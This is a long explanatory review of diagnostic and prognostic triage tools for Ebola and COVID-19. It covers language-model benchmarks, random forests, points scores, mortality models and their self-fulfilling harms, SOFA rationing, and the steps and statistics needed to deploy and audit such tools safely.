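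Training on the task itself worked better. Google's small Gemma model at first classified nearly every patient as viral, so its accuracy was 26%, the share of patients who had a virus. After the researchers rewarded it for assigning high probabilities to correct answers, its accuracy rose to 68%, with an AUC of 0.66. Always answering "non-viral" would still have been more accurate, at 74%. The trained model's specificity was 72%, which implies a sensitivity of about 57%.

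The random forest's results show that the records contained useful information, so the language models probably failed because they lacked knowledge of local patterns, such as which combinations of pulse, temperature and exposure go with a virus at these hospitals. Stronger models may narrow the gap, and the ones in this study are already old. But no one appears to have published a test of a newer language model on real suspected cases in any outbreak, including the current one.

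### Six models that sent no urgent patient home

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more flattering result for six language models. The models had to choose between referring a patient at once, referring them the same day, or treating them at the health centre. A program generated 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. In 100 cases the right answer was to refer at once. None of the models chose treatment at the health centre for any of these, and the paper gives all six a safety score of 100%.

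A program that always answers "refer now" would also have a safety score of 100%, and it would be right in half of all cases. Two of the models were less accurate than that, at 43% and 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 67.5%, followed by Llama 4 Scout at 59.5%. The other two models gave almost no answers in the required format. The scoring counted their unreadable answers as safe because they weren't "treat here", so only four models really passed the test.

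The perfect scores may therefore reflect general caution more than skill at recognising emergencies, as Gabriel and colleagues note. They did not report how often the models referred patients unnecessarily, an error that fills isolation wards in an outbreak, so their results cannot be used to tell caution from skill.

The test has other weaknesses. One author decided all the correct answers, and no panel of doctors checked them. That author also founded the Iyawo triage service, which runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first in the test. The paper concludes that systems with built-in WHO guidelines outperform general-purpose models, but all six models received the same prompt, so the test did not compare the two kinds of system. The eight illnesses include malaria, typhoid and meningitis but no viral haemorrhagic fever.

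Tests on real emergency patients give less reassuring results. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigned one of five levels of urgency to 10,030 patients from a US hospital database. Its errors leaned towards caution overall, with 29.5% of patients rated too high and 13.1% too low. But it gave a lower rating to 67.1% of the patients who belonged in the most urgent category. Nearly all of these ratings were too low by a single level. A safety score like IyàwóBench's would miss almost all of these errors because it counts only urgent patients sent home.

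Heerschap and colleagues also tried adding fixed rules to the model. When they ran the same cases 20 times, the version with rules gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the version without them was less consistent. But the version with rules was less accurate and ranked 85.1% of the most urgent patients too low, so choosing between the two on consistency alone would have favored the worse one.

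*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Greece. The best model agreed with the doctors' urgency level 61.7% of the time. But the study treated the doctors' decisions as correct, so it couldn't count a model as right when the doctor was wrong, and therefore couldn't show that a model is better than a doctor. Comparing the models' ratings with test results or the patients' later course would be fairer.

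Two larger comparisons with clinicians avoid that problem, but they measured the quality of written advice, which can't show whether a model would have picked out the infected patient in a queue. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with local clinicians on questions from Rwandan community health workers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 507 written cases in Kenya, where doctors rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

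Accuracy also depends on when a model is used. A finished medical record contains details the nurse learned only by the end of the conversation, and often reflects the nurse's choice of what was worth writing down. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed models a nurse-patient conversation a piece at a time. Every model agreed less well with the correct urgency level partway through than it did on completed records. The models picked up relevant details from later in the conversation, but they gave the correct level a lower probability as they read on. They also tended to choose middle urgency levels and agreed with each other more than with the correct answer, so asking several models for a second opinion would add little.

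### Simple scores and logistic regression

Points scores usually come from logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. The main theoretical advantage of tree-based models is that they can also learn that a finding means different things in different patients. Given enough patients, a random forest could discover that diarrhoea counts against Ebola early in the illness and for it later. But once somebody knows about such a pattern, a score on a paper card can include it, as the score by Ardiet and colleagues does.

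In practice, the advantage of machine learning is often small or absent. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, reviewed 71 studies that compared the two methods for medical predictions. Their AUCs did not differ on average in comparisons at low risk of bias. Machine learning had a higher average AUC only in comparisons at high risk of bias, by about as much as the difference between 0.75 and 0.81. The flawed Nigerian COVID-19 study by Ihenetu's group fits that pattern, since a random forest seemed to beat logistic regression easily.

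The simpler method probably suits triage data better, because most of the items are yes-or-no answers about symptoms and there are few infected patients from whom to learn complicated patterns. Machine learning is more useful for images, or for many continuous measurements such as pulse, temperature and blood results. This may be why trees did fairly well in the Sentinel data.

Simple scores have also performed well in a pandemic. The PRIEST study followed more than 20,000 adults who came to 70 UK emergency departments with suspected COVID-19. Its score adds age, sex and how well the patient normally functions to the routine measurements in NEWS2, an older early-warning score. In patients whose data were not used to build it, the PRIEST score had an AUC of about 0.80 for death or organ support, compared with about 0.77 for NEWS2 alone. Staff can work out either score by hand in a minute or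 two. The PRIEST score predicts who will deteriorate and does not predict who is infected, but its performance shows that a more complex model may have little room to improve on a simple score.

*Development of a Pediatric Ebola Predictive Score, Sierra Leone* used logistic regression on data from 1,054 children to produce a score out of 10 with an AUC of 0.80. At a cut-off of 3, the score identified 94% of children with Ebola but correctly ruled out only 30% of those without it. At a cut-off of 7, it identified 44% and ruled out 92%. The higher AUC of 0.85 in the Nigerian study doesn't show that tree-based models are better, because the patients and the diseases were different.

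Hartley and colleagues give the best argument for machine learning here, which is that a learning system could adapt as symptoms and patients' behaviour change with each outbreak. That is a good reason to refit a model every few weeks, but a team can refit a logistic regression just as often, using data from fewer patients, and print an updated score card.

### A fair comparison

Researchers who test the older scores in the current outbreak could also compare them with staff and newer models. At several treatment centres, the triage nurse would write down an estimate of each patient's chance of having Ebola and recommend a ward before any test result arrived. Researchers would then run a points score, a logistic regression, a tree-based model and a current language model using only the information recorded up to that point. They would fix every model and cut-off in advance, and every patient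 would get a PCR test.

The study should include more than the usual minimum of 100 infected patients. Suppose that, of 100 infected patients, staff catch 89 and a model catches 94. The model catches eight whom staff missed, and misses three whom staff caught. If the two were equally accurate, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. With 400 infected patients and the same proportions, that would happen less than 1% of the time. At the rate of positive samples in Ituri in June and July, finding 400 infected patients would require about 1,250 suspected cases.

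Researchers should also check whether a model helps with the patients whom staff misclassify. In Port Loko, about 17 of the roughly 305 patients in the lower-risk ward were infected. A model that found half of those 17 without flagging many of the others would be worth using alongside the nurses, even if it were no more accurate than they were overall.

A model that passes would then need a second test, in which some nurses see its estimate before deciding and others do not. People may override a good prediction, as the language models did with the random forest's, or follow a bad one. Researchers should report the results separately for experienced and newly recruited staff. The gap between Kailahun and Port Loko suggests that a simple score could help most where staff sort patients least well, so a health ministry could give it to those centres first.

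## Whether predicting who will die helps patients

Once a test has confirmed an infection, staff still have to decide who gets the most attention. A prognostic model can inform that choice, but staff can respond to a high predicted risk of death in two opposite ways. They can give the patient more care, such as closer monitoring or the first course of a scarce drug. Or, if there isn't enough care for everyone, they can give it to somebody more likely to survive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors already do both. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, and use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

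A wrong prediction harms different people in each case. Colubri, Hartley and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-learning Prognostic Models from the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, tested a model on 105 Ebola patients in Port Loko, Sierra Leone. The model predicted death for 78% of those who died and 32% of those who survived. The table applies these rates to 100 patients, 64 of whom die, roughly the death rate the published figures imply.

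| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted death | 50 | 12 |
| Model predicted survival | 14 | 24 |

If staff give extra care to the 62 patients the model predicts will die, the most serious error is missing the 14 other patients who died, since extra care might have saved some of them. The 12 survivors in the high-risk group get extra care they didn't need, which takes staff time but does them little harm. If staff instead withhold care from the 62, those 12 are in danger, because they survived with ordinary care and some of them would die without it.

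Giving extra care and withholding care therefore need different cut-offs. Colubri and colleagues predicted death whenever the estimated probability was above 50%. A lower cut-off would be better for deciding who gets extra care, because it would miss fewer deaths. Withholding care would be hard to defend even with a much higher cut-off, unless almost nobody above it survived.

### Models that predict death from Ebola

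In *Transforming Clinical Data into Actionable Prognosis Models* (2016), Colubri, Silver and colleagues made the first known attempt to predict Ebola deaths with machine learning. They had records of 106 infected patients from Kenema, Sierra Leone, but could use only 65, and just 21 patients in the dataset had complete information. They filled the gaps with values estimated from the rest of the data, trained about 6,100 models on different combinations of findings, and repeatedly tested each one on 6 to 10 patients. They then put 82 of the best models in a phone app, Ebola CARE, which they call a proof of concept. The app was wrong about only two of 34 patients, but some of those patients had also been in the training data, and predicting death for all 34 would have been wrong about only seven.

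The 2019 model used data from 470 patients at five treatment centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its predictors are age, viral load, temperature, bleeding, jaundice, breathlessness, difficulty swallowing and the number of days before the patient came in. A model with only age and viral load had about the same AUC. When the team tested the full model on the older Kenema data, only 11 of the 106 patients had complete records, so most of the result depends on estimated values. The two-predictor model's figures for Kenema are also doubtful, because five of them are identical to those for Port Loko, which looks like a copying error.

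Clinicians' overall impressions were also informative. At the Sierra Leonean centres, experienced staff rated patients from 0 (cured) to 5 (very sick). A model that used only this rating, age and temperature had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for a model based on a list of symptoms. Experienced staff's impressions may therefore be worth recording as a predictor.

The team built the 2019 model into another app, Ebola Care Guidelines, which works offline and highlights the treatment advice that matches a patient's symptoms. Staff can also set a score above which the app highlights more demanding care, such as intensive monitoring. The app can prompt staff to add care, but it never hides a recommendation or instructs them to withhold care.

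*Constructing, validating, and updating machine learning models to predict survival in children* (Genisca, Butler and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called EPiC, developed from data on 579 West African children with Ebola, 40% of whom died. It uses age, viral load, bleeding, diarrhoea, respiratory distress and difficulty swallowing. Its AUC hardly changed in 74 children from the 2018–2020 outbreak in the DRC, though with so few children the true value could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.88. Adding two blood tests, for signs of liver and muscle damage, raised the AUC to 0.95, but only 23 children had both results, and the researchers refitted the model on those same children. The researchers also left out every child who died on the day of admission, so nobody knows how well EPiC would have identified the children who needed help most urgently.

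Bearnot, Mbong and colleagues (2024), in *Derivation and Internal Validation of a Mortality Prognostication Machine Learning Model*, tried to update the prediction during treatment. They studied 310 adults at Mangina, in the DRC, 46.5% of whom died. Age and viral load at admission gave an AUC of 0.74. Adding blood tests from the first two days raised it to 0.84. The AUC reached 0.94 with results from days 3 and 4, and 0.96 with results from days 5 and 6.

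Some of that rise probably has little to do with the tests. Blood results were available for only 100 patients in the first period, 84 in the second and 69 in the third, so each AUC describes a different group. Clinicians decided whom to test, and some patients died before anyone could test them. It is also easier to tell who is dying on day 6 than on day 1, but by then there is less time to help them.

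| Model | Built on | AUC | New patients | AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola CARE (2016) | 65 patients, Sierra Leone | 0.8 or more | none | not measured |
| Ebola Care Guidelines (2019) | 470 patients, Liberia and Sierra Leone | 0.75 | 105 in Port Loko; 106 in Kenema | 0.82; 0.78 |
| EPiC (2022) | 579 children, West Africa | 0.77 | 74 children, DRC | 0.76 |
| Mangina model (2024) | 310 adults, DRC | 0.74, rising to 0.96 | none | not measured |

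Viral load, one of the strongest predictors, comes from the PCR test, so these models work best after the confirmatory result is back and are of little use for patients still waiting for one. Laboratories also measure viral load differently. They report it as the number of cycles a PCR machine needs to detect the virus, and about three fewer cycles means ten times as much virus. In the 2019 study, the average was 21.8 cycles at the Sierra Leonean centres and 27.7 at the Liberian ones, a difference that may come partly from the test kits. A model that uses the raw number from an unfamiliar laboratory could give wrong predictions for every patient there. All four models also come from outbreaks of the Zaire species, so they may not work for Bundibugyo.

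### A specificity of 100% from three survivors

*Bayesian predictive model of Ebola fatality* (Kebela, Kimpanga and colleagues, 2025) reports better figures than any of these, with 97.4% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The model works like the same group's diagnostic model, using seven specialists' estimates of how strongly each of eight groups of findings, such as bleeding and neurological problems, predicts death.

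The researchers tested the model on 42 cases that the experts had invented, and compared its predictions with the outcomes the experts had agreed on, which were 39 deaths and three survivals. The model correctly predicted 38 of the deaths and all three survivals, so the 100% specificity appears to rest on three invented patients. Even with real patients, three correct out of three would be compatible with a true specificity as low as 29%. Predicting death every time would have matched the experts in 93% of cases.

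The test shows that the model reproduces the experts' opinions, which is unsurprising because those experts supplied its numbers. Kebela and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the model on real deaths. They still conclude that their results will help treatment centres save more lives, which an invented test cannot establish.

### A three-marker rule for COVID-19

The best-known early model for COVID-19 deaths was much simpler. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 infected people in the Wuhan region. They used machine learning to select three markers: lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) and C-reactive protein. They reported that these markers predicted death or survival more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy.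 They suggested using the model to prioritise patients when hospitals were crowded and short of resources, in comments quoted in Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*.

Hospitals elsewhere soon tested the model. Quanjel and colleagues tried to replicate the results in Dutch patients, and Dupuis and colleagues reported "limited applicability" in intensive care. *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021) reported a third test and received a published reply.

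One likely problem is that the Wuhan team developed the model on each patient's final blood sample. Shortly before death or discharge, a dying patient's blood looks very different from a recovering patient's. Doctors allocating beds need a prediction at admission, when the two may look much the same.

British researchers developed the ISARIC 4C Mortality score from far more patients (35,463), and it has performed better in later tests, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.84 in several of them. But doctors can't decide what to do for a patient from a prediction of death alone, even a reliable one.

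### High risk and large benefit are different things

Scarce care saves the most lives when it goes to the patients whose chance of survival it improves most, who may be neither the sickest nor the healthiest. Suppose intensive nursing lowers one patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%, another's from 60% to 35%, and a third's from 95% to 93%. The second patient gains far more than the others, but staff would choose the third if they prioritised the highest risk, or the first if they prioritised the best chance of survival.

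Bearnot and colleagues suggest that their model could direct scarce drugs to the patients at highest risk. This is a good plan only if those patients also respond best to them, which a model of risk can't show.

Past treatment can also make the data misleading. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, point out that most prediction models are built from records in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. If a centre always gave confused patients their own nurse, and so few of them died, a model trained on its records would link confusion to a lower risk of death. If staff then used the low predicted risk to reassign those nurses, the patients would lose the care that had been keeping them alive.

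### How a harmful prediction can look accurate

If a prediction of death leads staff to give less care, it can help cause the death. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients this way while its AUC stays the same or rises.

Suppose a centre has 200 Ebola patients, 100 with a high viral load and 100 with a low one, and a model that predicts death for everyone with a high viral load. At first, all the patients receive full care, and 60 of the high group and 20 of the low group die. The model has correctly predicted 60 of the 80 deaths (a sensitivity of 75%) and 80 of the 120 survivors (a specificity of 67%). The AUC is the average of the two, or 0.71.

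The centre then moves its nurses away from the high group, and 80 of those patients die instead of 60, which is 20 more deaths. The model has now correctly predicted 80 of 100 deaths and 80 of 100 survivors, so its AUC has risen to 0.80. A manager who looked only at the AUC would wrongly conclude that triage had improved.

Suppose instead that the centre had given the high group extra care, and only 30 of them had died. The model would have predicted 30 of 50 deaths and 80 of 150 survivors, and its AUC would have fallen to 0.57. The same manager might then abandon the model, even though using it had saved 30 lives.

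| What staff do for the high-risk group | Deaths among 200 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same care as everyone else | 80 | 75% | 67% | 0.71 |
| Less care | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Extra care | 50 | 60% | 53% | 0.57 |

In a real shortage, the nurses would presumably have gone to other patients and might have saved more than 20 of them, which the AUC would not measure either.

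Calibration gives a better warning. The model predicted a 60% death rate in the high group, so an observed rate of 80% or 30% shows that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it has made no difference to outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only where it had no effect. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic, a mix of patients that doesn't change, and that either everyone or no one was treated at the start. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the basic problem doesn't depend on these assumptions.

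The harm can also grow if researchers retrain the model on the new records. The model will then predict an 80% risk of death for patients with a high viral load, and the case for withholding care from them will seem even stronger.

### Why new treatments make old predictions wrong

A model's predictions of death may be wrong if patients don't receive roughly the same care as those in the data used to build it. Suppose a new drug prevents a third of deaths. A patient with an 80% risk under the old model now has a risk of about 53%. If the drug works equally well for everybody, the model still ranks patients correctly, and researchers can fix it by lowering every probability by a third. If the drug works mainly in patients with a low viral load, the gap in risk between patients with low and high viral loads may change more than their ranking, and the model will need new weights.

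This problem may already have affected EPiC, which overestimated the children's risk of death in the DRC by about 10 percentage points. The treatment centre at Mangina was a site for a trial of Ebola drugs, including two antibody treatments that reduce deaths and that WHO now recommends for the Zaire species. These treatments and better general care may have lowered the children's risk. The 2019 model's errors followed a similar pattern within one epidemic. It underestimated the risk at Kenema early on, when care was less refined and many patients arrived late, and slightly overestimated it at Port Loko near the end.

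COVID-19 changed faster. Among patients in one New York hospital system, 21.0% died within 28 days in the first wave and 10.1% in the second. A model built on first-wave data still ranked second-wave patients fairly well (AUC 0.77) but consistently overestimated their risk of death.

An outdated prediction is most harmful when staff use it to withhold care, because they may give up on patients whom the new treatment would have saved. If a trial found an effective drug for Bundibugyo, that would be a good reason to suspend any existing mortality score until it is recalibrated.

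### Rationing by predicted survival

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US plans for a ventilator shortage ranked patients partly by SOFA, a score that adds up points for the failure of six organ systems. Raschke and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, tested how well it predicted death in 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who were about to go on a ventilator. Its AUC was 0.59, lower than the 0.66 for age alone. Ranking patients by a score with an AUC of 0.59 is not much better than a lottery, which would give every patient the same chance of getting a ventilator.

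SOFA's errors also differed by race. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 US hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, a widely used rationing plan wrongly placed 9.4% of all Black patients below the highest priority. Removing creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from the score reduced the racial gap.

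Age raises a similar concern, because older people are likely to come last when survival decides who gets care, and the models can be unreliable for them. Zahra, van Smeden and colleagues tested six COVID-19 models on 14,092 people aged 70 and over in the Netherlands. Most performed poorly in hospitals, general practice and nursing homes, with AUCs as low as 0.55.

Defenders of scores reply that the alternative is a choice at the bedside by an exhausted doctor whose biases nobody measures. Taking patients in order of arrival also favours people who can get to a hospital quickly. In *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage*, White and Lo (2021) kept short-term survival as a criterion but proposed adjusting the scores to offset social disadvantage. They opposed ranking people by long-term life expectancy.

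The defenders are right that a score's errors are easier to find and correct than a doctor's, as the creatinine result shows. That is a reason to record and audit all rationing decisions, but it doesn't make SOFA accurate enough to decide who gets a ventilator. Ashana's group did not compare the score with doctors' own choices, so its study can't show which is fairer.

Even with the errors corrected, a model could still lead to unjust decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that if a group has received poor care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for its members. A hospital that withholds treatment because of those predictions continues the neglect. In an Ebola outbreak, people from remote villages might die more often because they reach treatment late. Even if a score predicted this correctly, it would be a bad reason to treat them last.

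### What WHO's guidelines base care on

In June 2026 WHO published its first comprehensive guidelines for treating Ebola and Marburg diseases, including Bundibugyo. They contain 16 recommendations and stress early supportive care, according to allAfrica's *WHO Issues Comprehensive Guidelines On Filovirus Disease, Including Ebola and Marburg Disease*.

WHO's (2026) recommendations on fluids and laboratory monitoring depend on a patient's present condition, not a predicted risk of death. WHO suggests a set regimen of intravenous fluids for patients who are severely dehydrated and still losing fluid. It also strongly recommends, on low-certainty evidence, that clinicians decide on laboratory monitoring after assessing the patient instead of testing everyone routinely.

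That would make the Mangina model harder to use, because patients who look well might have no blood results to enter. WHO also wants laboratory monitoring to lead to treatment that could improve the outcome, and results to arrive in time to act on. A blood test done only to update a risk score would not meet that standard unless the score changed the patient's care.

### What would settle the question

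The most direct test is a trial that compares deaths with and without the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of caregivers to see the model's estimates or not. Researchers then compare outcomes for all patients in each group, so the results include any harm to patients the model labels low-risk. Comparing death rates before and after a centre adopts the model is weaker, because treatments and patients change over the same period.

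To detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%, such a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group if it randomised individuals, and more if it randomised whole teams or centres. The 2026 outbreak has had enough confirmed cases for a trial of this size. The trial should specify what staff do when the predicted risk is high, such as checking the patient every hour. Otherwise, a negative result could mean either that the prediction was useless or that nobody acted on it.

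A trial of withholding care would be much harder to justify. Researchers could instead record predictions without showing them to staff, treat everyone as usual, and count how many of the patients with the worst predictions survive. If one in five survives, as at Port Loko, the model should not be used to deny anyone care. If almost none survive, researchers would still need to find out whether different treatment could have saved those who died.

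Trials of new drugs could partly show whether predicting deaths helps patients, at little extra cost. Researchers already compare deaths between patients who receive a drug and those who don't. If they also calculated each patient's predicted risk of death at admission, they could see which risk groups benefit most, and a centre with too few doses could treat those patients first.

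## How to run a triage tool safely and measure what it misses

A triage tool can do well in every check against past records and still cause harm once staff act on its results. They may send infected patients it misses to a general ward, or stop testing the people it clears, so nobody finds out which of them were infected. The best-documented attempt to run a diagnostic triage model in a hospital during an outbreak was in Oxford, but the doctors there never saw the model's predictions.

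### CURIAL

CURIAL is a family of machine-learning models that estimate whether an emergency patient has COVID-19 from vital signs and routine blood tests. Soltan, Kouchaki and colleagues trained the first version on 437 infected patients and 114,957 people who had come to Oxford's hospitals before the pandemic and so could not have had the disease (*Rapid triage for COVID-19 using routine clinical data for patients attending hospital*, 2020). In a two-week test on 3,326 new arrivals at the same hospitals, its AUC was 0.88.

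In *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) then built two simpler versions. CURIAL-Lab needs blood results that take about an hour. CURIAL-Rapide needs only vital signs and a full blood count, which a bedside machine can produce in 10 minutes. The researchers tested both on 49,366 admissions at three other hospital groups, using a cut-off meant to catch 90% of infected patients. They also tested both on later patients in Oxford, where one of the cut-offs was meant to catch 80%. The table shows the results for CURIAL-Rapide at three of the four groups.

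| Hospital group | Infected | Intended sensitivity | Actual sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 2,012 of 22,857 | 80% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 of 37,896 | 90% | 83.5% | 63.6% |
| Bedfordshire | 144 of 1,177 | 90% | 74.3% | 81.8% |

The model ranked patients about equally well at all four groups, with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, but its sensitivity fell short of the target at each one. At Portsmouth, it missed about 330 infected patients, yet its negative predictive value was still 98.6%, mainly because about 95% of patients there were uninfected.

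Between February and May 2021, the team ran CURIAL-Rapide on 520 patients as they arrived at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. Half of the predictions were ready within 45 minutes of arrival, compared with 61 minutes for rapid antigen tests and 7 hours 37 minutes for PCR. Of the 436 patients who had PCR tests, ten were positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% corresponds to seven of eight infected patients, and the true value could be from 53% to 98%. The one miss may not have been an error, because that patient had tested positive ten days earlier, when the model did flag the infection, and the second PCR may have picked up harmless remnants of the virus.

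Soltan and colleagues emphasise that the model cleared 31 of the 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to an area for suspected COVID-19. But the model also wrongly flagged 52 uninfected patients. Only 22 of them can have been among the doctors' 53, so about 30 were people whom the doctors had correctly cleared. Replacing the doctors' judgement with the model's would therefore have moved 31 uninfected patients out of the suspect area and about 30 others into it. Staff could avoid wrongly adding patients by using the model only to release people whom doctors suspect, but sensitivity could then be no higher than the doctors' own 75%.

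The time saving was also hypothetical, because the researchers hid the predictions from doctors. In December 2020 the University of Oxford (2020) had announced a trial of the model "in the clinical pathway". After the pilot, the team was looking for public funding, according to Lovell in *New AI technology screens for COVID faster than lateral flow tests*. There appears to be no published study in which doctors acted on CURIAL's output.

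Later outbreaks have added little. In *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), an ICT&amp;health interview from October 2026, WHO Africa's Etien Luc Koua lists the digital tools in use against Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They include software that scans news and social media for signs of disease, a phone-based system that sorts alerts from the public, and a shared database that shows new laboratory results the same day. None of these tools estimates whether a particular patient is infected, but the database would make it much easier to check such estimates against test results.

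### Before anyone acts on the score

The first step is to write down the one decision the tool will inform. For example, a treatment centre might state that a score decides the order in which suspected patients aged 13 or over get a PCR test, and is not used to decide who leaves isolation. Without such a statement, staff tend to find new uses for a score that is already on the screen. Soltan and colleagues suggest several uses for CURIAL, including moving patients to COVID-free wards and choosing who gets a scarce rapid PCR test. They also suggest cutting back on routine PCR, but that would remove the main way to find the model's mistakes.

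The second step is a silent run, in which the tool scores real patients but care goes on as usual, as in the clinic studies of Ardiet's Ebola algorithm. Soltan and colleagues hid CURIAL's predictions partly to avoid influencing which patients going home got a PCR test. A silent run can also reveal practical problems missing from past records, such as blood results that arrive too late or questions that nurses skip when the queue is long. It can't show how staff will respond to the score.

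The length of a silent run should depend on how many infected patients it includes. Soltan and colleagues planned to review CURIAL-Rapide after 500 patients. They expected 15% to be infected, which would have given them more than the roughly 62 infected patients needed to measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. But infections in Britain were falling, and only 2.3% of the patients were infected. At that rate, they would have needed about 2,700 patients. An Ebola team, by contrast, could reach 62 infected patients in days.

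The third step is to choose a local cut-off, using the infected patients from the silent run. At Bedfordshire, the original cut-off missed about 26% of infected patients instead of the intended 10%. The team could have lowered it until the model caught 90% of the first few dozen infected patients, then checked the new cut-off on the next few dozen. The tradeoff would have been more false alarms. Building the model from several hospitals' data may also help. Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*, trained a new version at three hospital groups at once and averaged their cut-offs. On Bedfordshire's past records, its sensitivity was 89.7% and its specificity was 76.6%. Each hospital kept its patients' records on a small computer costing under £100 and shared only the model's settings. This arrangement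 might suit treatment centres that don't want records to leave the country.

### Passing uncertain patients to a clinician

If a tool can only output yes or no, its answer will sometimes be little better than a guess. Adding a third output, "uncertain", allows those patients to be referred to a clinician. Soltan and colleagues proposed something similar for CURIAL combined with a rapid antigen test. Patients with a positive antigen test would go to a COVID-19 ward, those negative on both to an ordinary ward, and those flagged only by CURIAL to an area with extra precautions until their PCR result came back. In the records of 3,207 patients, 355 of them infected, the antigen test alone missed 153 infections and the combination missed 42. However, roughly 570 uninfected patients would have had to wait in the area with extra precautions.

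Other researchers have the model estimate its own confidence. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that assigns emergency patients one of five levels of urgency. It processes the vital signs and the patient's main complaint separately, and its confidence falls when information is missing or the two conflict. When the model rated every patient in a large US dataset, it rated 9.6% as less urgent than they were. When it left the least certain 20% of cases to clinicians, it underrated the urgency of 4.7% of the rest.

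That is a real improvement, but it leaves many of the hard cases to clinicians. Out of 1,000 patients, the model alone underrates 96. If it passes 200 to clinicians, it underrates about 38 of the remaining 800, so the other 58 or so are among the 200. Patients are safer only if clinicians do better than the model on this unusually hard group. Qiang and colleagues used past records and did not test that.

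Deferral also works less well on unfamiliar patients, which is when staff need it most. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a model that decided 32% of cases itself on data like its training data, with 98% accuracy. On images from another source, it decided only 11.5%, with 93% accuracy. It correctly deferred more cases, but not enough to maintain its accuracy, and almost nine in ten cases went to specialists or back for further checks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model that deferred 75% of images of the digestive tract still found only 61% of the abnormalities in the quarter it kept. Most of its confident predictions were that an image was normal, and some of those were wrong.

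Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CURA* that language models trained on clinical notes sometimes confidently predict low risk for high-risk patients. No rule based on the model's confidence will catch these errors. Their training method penalises confident mistakes and made the predicted risks more accurate, though they tested it only on records from the same hospital database.

For Ebola, a simpler rule may do more good. The tool would return "uncertain" whenever a priority sign had no recorded answer, and a nurse would have to ask again before anyone treated the patient as low-risk. Most of the infected patients whom Ardiet's algorithm placed in the low-risk group were missing at least one such answer. Contact history alone was missing for about a fifth of all patients, so the extra work would be considerable but probably manageable. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm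 learns to say "I don't know"* describes a more elaborate version, a model that gives no prediction for patients too unlike those it was trained on.

### Why a tool can seem to miss nobody

Suppose 200 of 1,000 suspected patients are infected, and a tool flags 160 of them along with 240 uninfected people. Tests are scarce, so staff test only the 400 flagged patients. They find 160 infections, all of which the tool had flagged, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its true sensitivity is 80%, because the other 40 infected patients are among the 600 whom nobody tested.

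| | Infected | Not infected | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 240 | all 400 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 560 | none |

This is verification bias, which arises when the tool's own result determines who gets the confirmatory test. It also distorts specificity, which appears to be 0% when it is really 70%, because every uninfected person who was tested had been flagged by the tool. Staff can trust only the positive predictive value, 40%.

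A milder form of this problem affects studies in which doctors decide whom to test. In the CURIAL pilot, 84 of the 520 patients never had a PCR test. If two of them were infected and the model had cleared both, its sensitivity would have been seven out of ten instead of seven out of eight. In the 2020 study, Soltan and colleagues replaced untested patients and those who tested negative with similar people from before the pandemic, and the negative predictive value rose from 97.6% to 99.0%. This replacement corrects for infections that PCR overlooked, but it also removes any infected patient whom the model cleared and nobody tested, so it can't reveal those misses.

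The remedy is to set aside some tests for a random sample of unflagged patients. If staff in the example test 60 of the 600, they should find about four infections. Since they tested one in ten, they can estimate that the tool missed about 40 people, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. With a sample this small, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%. Testing 300 would narrow the range to about 73% to 86%.

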